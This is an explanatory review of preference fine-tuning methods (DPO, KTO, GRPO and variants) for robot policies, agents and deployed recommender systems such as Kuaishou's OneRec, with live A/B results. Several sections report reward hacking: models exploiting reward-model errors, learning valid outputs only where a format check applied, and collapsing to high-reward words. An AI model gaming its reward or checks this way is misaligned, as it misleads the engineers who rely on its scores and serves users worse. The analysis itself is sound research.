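With this substitution, the error should in theory be multiplied by a factor that varies with the chunk and with $u$. Liu folds this factor into $\beta$, but a constant can only roughly approximate it, so $\beta$ no longer sets a precise penalty for leaving the reference model. The error on a rejected chunk also has no upper limit, so the loss keeps falling as the model's predictions for that chunk get worse. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar loss for diffusion policies was unstable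 over repeated rounds of training, so it capped the rejected term.

Ordinary DPO has a related weakness. It depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other actions, which for a robot may be untried movements. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* combines DPO with an imitation term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen actions.

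Liu's experiments show that training with the stand-in is stable, but not that it helps. In Liu's simulation runs, π0.5 averaged 98.0 percent success both before and after DPO, with identical scores on all four groups of tasks. Its developers had published a lower figure, 96.85 percent, for the model before DPO.

Rho and colleagues avoid likelihoods. A person picks the best attempts from a batch, and the model learns to generate movements under two conditions, one based on the preferred attempts and one on all successful attempts so far. When the robot acts, the program amplifies the difference between the two predictions, by a factor of five in their simulations with π0.5. This can take the policy beyond anything in the batch, but the most aggressive settings made the robot fail more often. Forecasting models that output a plain number also lack a likelihood, so TimeHF, the sales-forecasting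 system at JD.com, adds a probability distribution.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose a robot grasps a cup well but then drops it beside the saucer. If this attempt is the rejected one, the trajectory loss makes every action in it less probable, including the good grasp. *RoDiF* (2026), which applies DPO to diffusion policies, explicitly states the underlying assumption that if a person prefers one trajectory, each of its actions is probably better than the corresponding action in the other.

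With enough pairs, some of these errors average out. Good grasps appear in both successful and failed attempts, so training sometimes raises their probability and sometimes lowers it. Clumsy releases appear mostly in failures, so training mostly lowers theirs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found that DPO can assign some credit to individual words in this way. But physical robots produce far fewer attempts than a language model produces answers, so the averaging may take too long to be useful.

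Trajectories of unequal length make the problem worse. An agent that operates a phone may need more steps for a user who wants strict privacy settings than for one who does not. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that lining up such trajectories step by step requires empty placeholder steps, which add noise. Its method gives more weight to the steps that reflect the user's privacy preference and less to the placeholders.

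Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, split each attempt into stages instead. For picking up and placing an object, the stages are reach, grasp, transport and place. Hand-written rules mark the boundaries: reaching ends when the gripper touches the object, grasping ends when the object rises above a small height, and transport ends when it comes close enough to the goal. The algorithm compares two attempts at a stage only if the previous stage succeeded, so an attempt that never grasped the cup tells the policy nothing about placing it. Each stage $k$ gets the score

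$$\hat{q}_k(\tau) = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t \in \text{stage } k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \lambda\,\ell_k(\tau)$$

where $T_k$ is the number of steps in the stage, $\ell_k$ is a cost and $\lambda$ is its weight. For reaching, the cost is the average distance between gripper and object. The loss applies the DPO formula to each stage's scores and averages the results over the stages. Dividing by $T_k$ stops long stages from dominating.

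Xu and colleagues include the cost so that training can distinguish clean successes from clumsy ones. But the cost of a recorded attempt is fixed, so it changes only how strongly a pair affects the policy. If the chosen attempt already has the lower cost, that difference accounts for part of the preference, and training adjusts the policy less. A cost advantage worth 1 inside $\sigma$ cuts the initial adjustment by nearly half, which seems to work against their purpose.

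In simulation, training on stage-level pairs instead of whole-trajectory pairs raised OpenVLA's average success from 44 to 52 percent on one set of tasks and from 18 to 21 percent on another. Reinforcement learning with fresh attempts in the simulator reached 93 and 71 percent even without stages, so better credit assignment did not make up for the lack of new experience. Finer labels can also give worse results, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared preferences at every step with whole-trajectory pairs. They blame noise in the step-level labels.

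### Situations that happen only once

A proper preference pair needs two attempts from the same situation. A simulator can return to an earlier moment, but a real car cannot go back to the junction where its driver took over. GRPO has the same difficulty because it compares several outputs for one situation.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) creates the second option without carrying it out. At each step of an expert's recorded trajectory, the method samples four possible next actions from the model being trained. It discards any equivalent to the expert's action and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected output. Both actions belong to the same situation, so it is clear which step the label refers to. On simulated retail customer service, a language model's success rate was 41.4 percent with this method, compared with 21.7 percent with imitation alone and 40.0 percent with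 GRPO. But the method assumes that the expert's action was better. If the ring road and the centre were equally good, the policy would still learn to avoid whichever one the expert didn't take.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs no second option. It trains on single examples labelled good or bad, and Xiong and colleagues extend it to trajectories. Training maximises the value

$$v(\tau) = \begin{cases} \lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(\tau) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_-\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h(\tau)]\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

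The baseline $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model along a trajectory, and it replaces the missing comparison trajectory. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 2$ and a log-ratio of $h(\tau) = 5$, a good trajectory has a value of $0.574\lambda_+$, and training raises its probability further. A bad trajectory with the same log-ratio has a value of $0.426\lambda_-$, and training lowers its probability. The weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ let engineers weight a rare takeover more heavily than a mile of uneventful driving.

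The function $\sigma$ is nearly flat far from zero, so an example to which the policy assigns a very low probability has little effect. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but a policy may also learn little from a correct manoeuvre that it almost never makes.

Unpaired labels bring back the problem of easy situations, because $V(s_0)$ no longer cancels. On an empty road, almost any driving earns a good label. In the example of the two grasps, with equal weights at the start of training, the safe grasp gets 90 upward adjustments and 10 downward ones per 100 attempts, while the risky grasp gets 60 and 40. If the policy's attempts include both grasps in similar situations, training favors the safe one. If they include only the risky grasp, training reinforces it because it succeeds more often than it fails.

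### One choice from many

Recommender systems have plenty of alternatives. A user who sees ten videos and plays one has apparently passed over nine, and DPO would have to split this into nine separate pairs. S-DPO, a 2024 method for recommenders based on language models, compares the chosen video with all the others at once. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, explain it using a weight for each item $e$:

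$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}} = -\log \frac{w(e_w)}{w(e_w) + \sum_{j} w(e_j)}, \qquad w(e) = \exp\big(\beta\,h(e)\big)$$

Here $h(e)$ is the item's log-ratio, and the sum runs over the rejected items. With only one rejected item, the formula is ordinary DPO. Suppose the played video has weight 1, one rejected video has weight 2 and the other eight have weight 0.5. S-DPO pushes down the video with weight 2 four times as hard as each of the other eight, whereas nine separate pairs would push it down only twice as hard. S-DPO therefore concentrates training on the mistake the policy is most likely to make.

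If the user liked several videos, the standard extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings has to add up every order in which those videos could have come first. Ten liked videos have 3,628,800 orders, and even a mathematical shortcut needs about a thousand terms. Mult-DPO replaces this with a simpler event. It imagines drawing as many videos as the user liked, independently and in proportion to their weights, and calculates the chance of drawing each liked video exactly once. Apart from a constant, the loss is

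$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}} = -\sum_{e \in \text{liked}} \log \frac{w(e)}{\sum_{e' \in \text{all}} w(e')}$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that this loss, with the constant included, is an upper bound on the exact loss, so reducing it lowers the highest value the exact loss can take. With two liked videos out of ten and equal weights, the simpler event has a probability of 2 percent and the exact one 2.2 percent. The approximation gets looser as the policy gives more weight to the liked videos, because independent draws can pick the same video twice. If the policy gives the rejected videos no weight, the simpler event has a probability of at most 50 percent, which it reaches only when the two liked videos have equal weights. The loss therefore favours equal weights among liked videos, although the user expressed no such preference.

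Mult-DPO outperformed other versions of DPO on offline recommendation benchmarks. It can treat items the user never interacted with as rejected, which may include videos the user never saw and might have enjoyed. Kuaishou's recommender OneRec instead generates its own candidates and uses a reward model to form preference pairs from them.

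## How are deployed recommender systems fine-tuned on preferences?

When someone opens a video app, a recommender system picks a few videos from an enormous catalogue and shows them without anyone checking the choice. Most large platforms use one model to retrieve a pool of candidates, another to narrow it down and a third to rank what is left. A *generative recommender* replaces some or all of these stages with a single model that generates recommendations piece by piece, as a language model generates text. The model assigns a probability to every possible recommendation, so engineers can train it with DPO or GRPO.

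### Videos as short codes

A model cannot have a separate word for each of several billion videos. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou instead identifies each video by three codes, which together form a *semantic ID*. Another network first turns the video's content into a long list of numbers, which represents a point in space. The system finds the nearest of 8,192 reference points, and that point's number becomes the first code. It then subtracts the reference point and repeats the search on the remainder with a second set of 8,192 points, and again with a third. This is like measuring a length in metres, then the remainder in centimetres and then in millimetres. Similar videos tend to share their first code, so what the model learns about one video also helps it with others, including new ones.

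The model reads the codes of 256 videos that the user watched properly, liked or shared, or that led them to follow someone. It then generates fifteen codes that represent a list of five videos. The probability of the list is the product of the fifteen codes' probabilities, and no outside events intervene during generation. DPO therefore works here much as it does for text, without the bias that events such as slipping grippers and traffic jams cause in other applications, although chance still affects how long the user watches.

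### How OneRec gets its preference pairs

Kuaishou first trains the model to imitate good sessions from its logs. A session counted as good if the user watched at least five videos, spent more than a set amount of time, or took an action such as liking or sharing a video. User behaviour therefore shapes the model even before preference training starts.

DPO then needs two lists for the same user at the same moment, but the user sees only one. The engineers fill this gap with a reward model, which they train on logged sessions to predict watch time, views, follows and likes. Training then proceeds in rounds:

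1. The program randomly selects 1 percent of the training examples.
2. For each one, the current model generates 128 lists by *beam search*, a procedure that keeps only the most probable partial lists after each code.
3. The reward model scores all 128.
4. The list with the highest score becomes the chosen output and the one with the lowest score the rejected output.
5. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, while it continues to imitate good sessions. The model from the previous round serves as the reference model.

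The rejected list is the worst of 128 lists produced by beam search, so it is a mistake the model might make. A random list of videos would usually be so bad that the model would hardly ever produce it, and training against it would teach the model little.

The engineers use only 1 percent of the data because generating 128 lists takes a lot of computing power. In their offline tests, 1 percent of the data achieved about 95 percent of the best result, and using 5 percent took five times as much computing power.

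The "preference" in this process is a reward model's prediction of engagement, and no person compares two lists. The reward model was trained on lists that Kuaishou had already shown, so its score for an unusual new list is an extrapolation.

The offline results need particular caution because the reward model that selected the pairs also scored the trained model. The reward model estimated that the maximum probability of a like rose from 6.6 to 12.0 percent, but in live use the team found that the trained model was weak on likes.

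Deng and colleagues tested OneRec live on 1 percent of the traffic on Kuaishou's main page, using an A/B test that randomly assigned traffic to OneRec or the existing staged system. Total watch time rose by 1.21 percent without preference alignment and by 1.68 percent with it, so preference alignment accounts for 0.47 percentage points, or 28 percent of the total gain. Increasing the model from 0.1 billion to 1 billion parameters had added 0.64 points. With the full system, the average time spent on each video rose by 6.56 percent. If both measures cover the same videos, people watched about 4.6 percent fewer of them.

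### From pairs to a learned score

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version of Kuaishou's OneRec that generates one video at a time instead of a list and replaces DPO with a variant of GRPO. For 1 percent of users, the model generates 512 videos, and a reward model gives each a preference score (*P-Score*).

Recommender engineers usually predict clicks, likes, comments and watch time separately, then add up the predictions using hand-set weights. The P-Score network instead learns a single number $p$ from all the signals. For each signal $k$, such as a like, the loss compares $p$ with what the user did and multiplies the result by a weight $w_k$. The team argues that this gives each user a more personal score than a weighted sum.

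The loss itself suggests a smaller difference. If each signal has one fixed weight, the value of $p$ that minimises the loss is

$$p^* = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, P(\text{signal } k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

which is again a weighted average. Suppose that a user will click with a probability of 60 percent and like the video with a probability of 5 percent, and that the weights are 1 and 4. The ideal P-Score is $(0.6 + 4 \times 0.05)/5 = 0.16$. The probabilities are personal, but the engineers still decide how many clicks a like is worth, and the answer is the same for everyone.

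The GRPO variant, called *early clipped GRPO* or ECPO, fixes an instability. GRPO's clipping doesn't restrain the update when an output has a negative advantage and its probability has grown a lot since the model produced it. If the probability has grown fivefold and the advantage is −1, the term in the objective is −5, and training pushes the output down five times as hard as usual. ECPO changes the ratio to

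$$\rho_i' = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\max\big(\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/(1+\varepsilon+\delta),\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)\big)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the sample. The ratio can no longer exceed $1+\varepsilon+\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the team's choice of $\delta = 0.1$, the push is at most 1.3 times as hard as usual. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so the output still becomes less probable.

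ECPO also drops the KL penalty. To keep the model stable, the team instead continues training it to imitate logged sessions, excluding the half with the shortest viewing time.

### When training breaks the output

The model identifies a video by three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. That allows about 550 billion combinations, far more than the number of videos on Kuaishou, so most combinations do not correspond to any video. After imitation training, the model generated mostly valid combinations, but the valid share fell below 50 percent once the team added reinforcement learning.

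The favoured explanation is a *squeezing effect*. When training makes a poor video less probable, most of the lost probability goes to the output that was already most probable. Many other valid videos also lose probability, until they are no more likely than meaningless codes.

The team responded by adding a *format reward*. For each user, the program picks five of 128 generated outputs at random, gives the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignores the others. Punishing invalid codes instead would add more of the negative updates that caused the squeezing. The share of valid outputs rose to 95 percent, and in live use the format reward increased time in the app by 0.13 percent.

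The random choice mattered. In another version, the program checked the five most probable outputs. These soon became 100 percent valid, but validity across all 128 outputs rose and then fell, because the model learned to write valid codes only where the reward applied.

Recommenders trained on past viewing tend to offer more of the same. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind and YouTube used a language model to suggest topics that a user had not tried, on a short-video platform with billions of users. The model receives two of the user's interests and names a new one, and an ordinary recommender then chooses videos within it. The team fine-tuned the model on fewer than 8,000 examples so that it would keep its general knowledge.

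When the team applied standard RLHF to make the suggestions more appealing, the share of answers in the correct format fell from over 99 percent to 2 percent within 5,000 steps. The model also learned which words earned high rewards and kept suggesting "cat", "BTS" and "toys".

Wang and colleagues stopped trying to change the generator and instead trained a second language model to predict how viewers respond to a suggestion, using clicks, viewing time and similar feedback averaged over many people with the same pair of interests. The generator produces five times as many suggestions as the platform needs, and the second model selects the best. Both models run in advance and the platform only looks up the stored suggestions for a pair of interests, so users do not wait longer.

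For the second model, the team tried pairwise labels, which record only which of two topics did better, and pointwise labels, which record a normalised score for each topic. The pointwise version did slightly better in live tests and took half as long to train, so the platform adopted it. Feedback from many users lets engineers measure how well each topic does, and converting those measurements into pairs discards information.

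### Training the generator or selecting from its outputs

YouTube's solution raises the question of whether a recommender's generator needs preference training if a reward model can pick from its outputs afterwards. In a second OneRec test relevant to this question, Kuaishou compared OneRec with the staged system for one week on 5 percent of the traffic in its main app and in a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. After reinforcement learning, the generator alone roughly matched the staged system, with time in the app changing by +0.01 percent in the main app and +0.06 percent in Kuaishou Lite. When a reward model also selected among the generator's outputs, the gains were 0.54 percent and 1.24 percent.

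Selection also reversed some losses. In the main app, likes fell by 2.0 percent and follows by 2.9 percent with the generator alone, but rose by 2.4 and 3.2 percent with selection. Even matching the old staged system had some value for Kuaishou, which puts OneRec's running costs at 10.6 percent of that system's. OneRec later handled about a quarter of all requests.

Kuaishou's advertising system shows why much still depends on how ads are selected after they are generated. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xiao, Sheng et al., 2026) compared the ten candidate ads with the highest expected revenue with the ten to which the generator assigned the highest probability. Only about 2 percent of the first group appeared in the second. The generator had learned which ads people tend to respond to, which is a poor guide to which ads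 earn the most.

Selection at the end cannot recover an ad that beam search has already discarded. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained small networks to predict a partial code's value, defined as the average value of the sampled ads that begin with it. This also helps with credit assignment, because a good first code is no longer penalized for a bad last one. During beam search, the system ranks partial codes by both probability and predicted value. The overlap between the two top tens rose to about 30 percent, before any final reranking. But the added steps cut the number of requests the system could handle per second by a quarter.

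Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, take the idea further and leave the generator unchanged. At each step, their program ranks every possible next code $j$ by

$$\log P(j) + \frac{R(j)}{\beta}$$

where $P(j)$ is the generator's probability and $R(j)$ is the predicted reward. This is the best policy under the RLHF objective, with the generator as the reference model, applied to one code at a time. With $\beta = 0.5$, a code with a probability of 10 percent overtakes one with 30 percent if its reward is at least 0.55 higher. The formula is exact for a single choice. Over several codes, its success depends on how well the reward model can judge a video from its first code or two.

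Guided decoding appeals to companies mainly because engineers can change the reward weights while the system is running. Yang and colleagues point out that, by contrast, DPO and GRPO build a preference into the generator, so a company must retrain it whenever business goals change.

### How much of the gain comes from preference training?

Most live tests compare a whole new system with an old one, so the reported gain also includes the effects of a larger model, better codes and other changes. The clearest breakdown comes from *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several training methods live on otherwise similar versions of Kuaishou's advertising system. Supervised training alone raised revenue by 2.80 percent over the older, non-generative system. The gain was 3.16 percent with DPO added, 3.21 percent with GRPO and 3.86 percent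 with the paper's own method, RSPO.

In RSPO, an ad's value is its expected revenue per thousand showings, as predicted by a reward model. RSPO compares each ad with every less valuable ad in the same list and treats the more valuable one as preferred, whatever the user thinks of it. It gives more weight to a comparison if swapping the two ads would make a bigger difference to the ranking.

| Live test | Compared with | Gain of the full system | Added by preference training |
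|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, video feed | Staged system | Watch time +1.68% | 0.47 points |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, two video apps | Staged system | App time +0.54% and +1.24% | 0.26% and 0.22%, from a separate comparison |
| Xue and colleagues, advertising | Non-generative ad system | Revenue +4.28% | 0.36 points with DPO, 0.41 with GRPO, 1.06 with RSPO |
| Xiao and colleagues, advertising | Xue and colleagues' system | Revenue +3.07% | 0.28 points |

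In three of the four tests, at least one of the preference-training methods tried added well under half a point, though even that is a lot of money or viewing time on a platform with 400 million users. In Xiao and colleagues' system, reranking the finished candidates added 0.58 points, about twice as much as preference training. However, they added the components one after another, so later components could only make gains that earlier ones had not already made.

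The last column also depends on what counts as preference training. Xue and colleagues' supervised stage already gave more weight to purchases than to clicks and more weight to users who were worth more to advertisers, and it trained the model to predict an ad's revenue. Those changes added 0.88 points, at least part of which would count as a gain from preference training under a broader definition.

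Wang and colleagues compared YouTube's system with the same topic-suggesting model running without the second model. The whole gain therefore came from alignment with user feedback, through extra sampling and selection rather than fine-tuning of the topic-suggesting model. They show the results only as graphs. People watched more of the recommended videos to the end and engaged with a wider range of topics, while the share of unfamiliar topics fell slightly. The range of topics grew more among active users, possibly because they supply more of the feedback.

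Other deployments do not isolate the effect of preference training. *RankGR* (2026) used a form of DPO that works on whole lists for the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. In a test on 5 percent of traffic, transactions rose by 0.57 percent, but the new model differed from the old one in two components.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) introduces RPORec, in which a language model writes a short analysis of what a user might want. GRPO rewards the analysis for helping a second model rank the item the user actually chose above others, for being concise, and for following the right format. In a large advertising system, the analyses were added as an input to the existing ranking model. A seven-day A/B test on 10 percent of traffic, covering about 40 million users, found a revenue gain of 1.348 percent. The test cannot show whether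 GRPO improved the analyses, because the old ranking model had none. Removing the reinforcement learning stage sharply reduced accuracy, but only in an offline test on Amazon data.

HERO, a shopping recommender on Alibaba's wholesale site 1688, had the best-documented live test. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 15-day test, in which users were randomly assigned to three equal groups. Sales were 3.412 percent higher with HERO than with the existing generative recommender (95 percent confidence interval, 0.759 to 6.065 percent).

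HERO achieves that gain without preference pairs or rewards. Its model generates codes and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible code at each step. A single teacher would favour bestsellers, so Yi and colleagues trained one mostly on popular items and another mostly on unpopular ones. In their offline tests on data from 1688.com, a version trained with GRPO predicted clicks slightly less well than one trained with ordinary supervised learning.

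HERO's confidence interval is more than five points wide, while most of the gains from preference training in the table are below half a point. The Kuaishou papers give no intervals for these gains. The OneRec gains are probably not just noise, because sales vary much more from user to user than viewing time does, and Kuaishou treats a 0.1 percent change in app time as statistically significant. The smaller differences in advertising revenue, such as the 0.05 points between DPO and GRPO, are not enough to rank the methods without an interval.

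## What went wrong when recommenders were rewarded for engagement?

Kuaishou judged OneRec mainly by watch time and time in the app, which are close to what it had trained the model to increase, so gains on those measures don't show whether the recommendations were better. Some of the best evidence comes from live tests in which Kuaishou's engineers used a deliberately narrow reward and recorded what else changed.

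### Rewarding predicted viewing

*OneRec Technical Report* describes tests in which the reward for a video was another model's estimate of the probability that the user would view it. The team compared each version of OneRec with the older staged system and varied how many videos the model generated per request.

| Videos generated | Reinforcement learning | Predicted viewing rate | Watch time | App time | Videos viewed |
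|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 0.198 | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | 0.214 | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 512 | No | 0.244 | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | 0.249 | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

With 32 candidates, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the gain in watch time and more than doubled the loss in videos viewed, but with 512 it slightly reduced both. Reinforcement learning probably had little to add at 512 because generating more candidates is itself a way to increase the reward. A larger pool is more likely to contain a video with a high predicted viewing rate. Even without reinforcement learning, going from 32 to 512 candidates raised that rate by 24 percent and reduced videos viewed by another 11 percentage points.

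Users were watching fewer videos for longer. If both measures cover the same videos, the average time per video rose by about 6 percent in the first row of the table and 26 percent in the third. Some users may prefer this, but nobody asked them whether they did. The OneRec team took the drop in videos viewed as a warning that the reward did not reliably identify good recommendations. When the team switched to the P-Score, which combines several kinds of behaviour, reinforcement learning raised the number of videos viewed by 0.17 percent in the main app and 0.35 percent in Kuaishou Lite.

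Another test compared training samples from the current model with samples from the model before reinforcement learning. Using the current model's samples raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.61 percent, but watch time by only 0.79 percent. App time rose by 0.04 percent, less than the 0.1 percent that Kuaishou counts as significant. The team blamed a poorly defined reward that had led to "slight reward hacking".

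The word "slight" seems fair, since app time did not fall. But other tests in the series show that the offline reward only loosely tracks live results. Sampling 512 videos per user during training instead of 128 raised the predicted viewing rate by only 2 percent but added 0.33 percentage points of app time. An engineer choosing between these two changes by their reward scores would have picked the wrong one.

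### Content farms

Unless engineers filtered its output, OneRec also showed more videos from viral content farms, which are accounts that mostly repost or recut existing videos. The P-Score rates one video for one user and does not account for the overall mix of videos in the feed.

The team therefore set a target share for these videos. Whenever their share exceeded the target, the program multiplied their reward by a factor between 0 and 1. GRPO compares each video's reward with its group's average, so this cut can make a video less likely when training would otherwise have made it more likely. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a farm video that scores 0.30 in a group averaging 0.20 drops to 0.15, which is below the average.

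The correction reduced exposure to content farms by 9.59 percent while watch time and app time held steady. Because neither measure rose, engagement data alone would have given Kuaishou no reason to make the change. Someone had to notice the problem, decide how much of this content was acceptable and find a way to label it.

### Does real feedback prevent reward hacking?

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) proposes rewarding OneRec for what users actually did, to stop it from exploiting a reward model's errors. The report claims this "can avoid the issue of reward hacking", but elsewhere claims only that real feedback reduces the risk.

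The new reward uses viewing time. Raw viewing time would favour long videos, so the program first sorts each user's past videos into groups of similar length. It then gives video $i$ the score

$$q_i = \frac{\text{past videos of similar length that the user watched for no longer than video } i}{\text{all past videos of similar length}}$$

Suppose someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video. If they watched 17 of their last 20 videos of about that length for 40 seconds or less, this video scores 0.85. Videos with scores in the top quarter of their training batch receive an advantage of +1. Any video the user marked with "dislike" receives −1, and training ignores the rest.

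In the first live test, the engineers trained only on feedback about videos that the older staged system had chosen. Compared with the first OneRec, watch time in the main app rose by 1.05 percent, but videos viewed fell by 0.90 percent and comments fell by 4.98 percent. The narrow reward in the earlier tests had a similar side effect, although this test used real feedback. The engineers then added feedback on videos that OneRec had chosen. With the same reward formula, videos viewed rose by 0.72 percent and comments by 6.39 percent. So the side effects depended heavily on which videos the feedback was about.

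A second test compared the two types of reward directly. All three versions tested used OneRec-V2's new architecture, which accounts for part of each version's gain over the first OneRec.

| Change from the first OneRec, main app | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App time | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
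| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |

App time was 0.03 percentage points higher with the reward from real feedback than with the reward model, and 0.05 points higher in Kuaishou Lite. By Kuaishou's standard, both differences are too small to distinguish the two rewards. The reward model did much better on likes and comments. Kuaishou's explanation is that the reward model combines many goals, while the reward from real feedback depends mainly on viewing time. Neither result tests the claim about reward hacking, which would require a measure of whether users were better off.

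Real feedback removes one source of error, because a policy can no longer be rewarded for mistaken predictions about unwatched videos. But the inversion problem remains, because a video can still score highly when its ending is delayed. Comparing a video with the user's own history corrects for length, but the videos that held someone longest still score highly even if that person regrets most of an evening's viewing. The "dislike" button misses any displeasure too mild to make someone press it.

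Viewers' feedback also leaves out the people who make the videos, so a creator whose first video reaches almost nobody has no way to register that in the reward. Kuaishou sent all requests from a separate 1 percent test group to OneRec-V2. In the main app, likes rose by 15.0 percent and comments by 29.2 percent. Views of cold-start videos (new ones with little viewing history) fell by 44.7 percent in the main app and by 36.7 percent in Kuaishou Lite.

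### When to trust a reward model

Reward scores were also only weakly linked to live results in JD.com's shopping recommender. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used click predictions from the company's existing ranking model as the reward. Training with GRPO alone raised the predicted click reward of the top ten recommendations by 9 percent, but the share of cases in which those ten included the product the user chose next fell from 11.01 to 10.39 percent. Invalid product codes rose from 0.08 to 0.89 percent of outputs.

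Mixing GRPO with supervised training in a fixed proportion looked better offline, where the click reward rose by 21 percent and accuracy stayed at about its starting level. But in a two-week live test, there was no statistically significant change in product page views (+0.09 percent), click-through rate (−0.09 percent) or dwell time (+0.01 percent).

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the ranking model's training data, which cover only products that users were shown. The model may therefore overrate popular products and underrate those it has seldom encountered. Their method, AdaGRPO, applies GRPO to a training example only if it passes two checks, and otherwise uses supervised learning alone:

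1. The policy ranks the product that the user chose outside the top third of its candidates, so there is something to learn.
2. The reward model ranks that product in the top third and puts five unrelated products, borrowed from other users' candidates, in the bottom tenth.

In an eight-day live test, AdaGRPO raised page views by 0.43 percent, the click-through rate by 0.27 percent and dwell time by 0.23 percent, all statistically significant. The two live tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so comparing them does not measure how much the checks contributed.

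The offline evidence for the checks is weaker than it first appears. Across all examples, the reward model ranked the chosen product only half a place higher among 50 candidates than the policy did. On examples that passed the first check, it ranked the product 11 places higher. But the policy had ranked those products about 30th, and a random order would have put them near 25th on average, so chance alone would account for almost half of the improvement. The second check keeps only examples where the reward model already ranks the product highly, which guarantees a larger improvement.

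AdaGRPO has not solved reward hacking at scale either. When the team gave standard GRPO much more training data, accuracy dropped sharply as the policy exploited the reward model's flaws. The reported experiments therefore use about 175,000 sequences from a single week.

### Training on survey answers

A platform can also survey its users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, which trains one of Kuaishou's ranking models on survey answers. A small panel below the video asks whether the user is satisfied with it, and the user can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

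The panel appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and users respond to fewer than 2 percent of the panels, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields a stated preference. The panel also appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video. People who swipe away immediately never see it, so their opinion reaches the model only through their behaviour.

In ordinary training, the mass of behavioural data would drown out so few answers. EASQ gives them a small satisfaction network of their own, which builds on the main model's internal calculations but cannot alter its parameters. This network learns to score videos that users called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. The main model, which alone determines the ranking that users see, trains on behaviour and also on a DPO loss over the survey pairs:

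$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat{y}_w}{\hat{y}_l} - \log\frac{\hat{s}_w}{\hat{s}_l}\right]\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the main model's score, $\hat{s}$ is the satisfaction network's score, and $w$ and $l$ mark the satisfying and unsatisfying videos. These scores replace the probabilities in ordinary DPO, and the satisfaction network replaces the reference model.

An ordinary reference model is frozen, but the one in EASQ keeps changing and is trained on the same survey answers that the loss uses. It therefore cannot keep the main model close to its earlier behaviour, so the continued training on behavioural data has to do that. The loss keeps falling as the main model separates the two videos more widely than the satisfaction network does, so it doesn't train the main model to copy that network.

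The choice of reference also matters little. Suppose the main model scores both videos equally, while the satisfaction network gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With EASQ's $\beta$ of 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $-0.1 \times \ln 4 = -0.139$. Training pushes the main model only 7 percent harder than it would if the satisfaction network had scored the videos equally. In practice, the loss is close to an ordinary ranking loss on the survey pairs.

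Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1 percent of traffic in two parts of Kuaishou's platform. Satisfaction in the survey rose by 0.93 percent in one part and 0.53 percent in the other, and dissatisfaction fell by 0.65 and 1.13 percent. App time also rose, by 0.40 and 0.34 percent, so satisfaction improved without a loss of engagement.

These results reflect all the changes together. The team isolated the DPO loss only in offline tests, where removing it reduced performance. The survey that measured the gain also supplied the training labels, so the improvement may not extend to the great majority of users, who never answer it. Seven-day retention, a partial check from outside the survey, rose by 0.04 percent in both parts of the platform.

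### Facebook's hand-set weights

Facebook had faced the same problem years earlier with a hand-written reward. In early 2018 it changed its news feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which draws on leaked documents, lists the points a post could earn: 1 for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a comment, depending on its length. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that an emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted as much as five likes.

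The formula gave a furious comment the same points as a kind one, though a long comment may well be a better sign of a meaningful exchange than a like. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about a BuzzFeed post on things that white people say. The post drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking it or arguing with each other about race. At 15 points each, those comments would have been worth the same as 240,000 likes. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to find readers.

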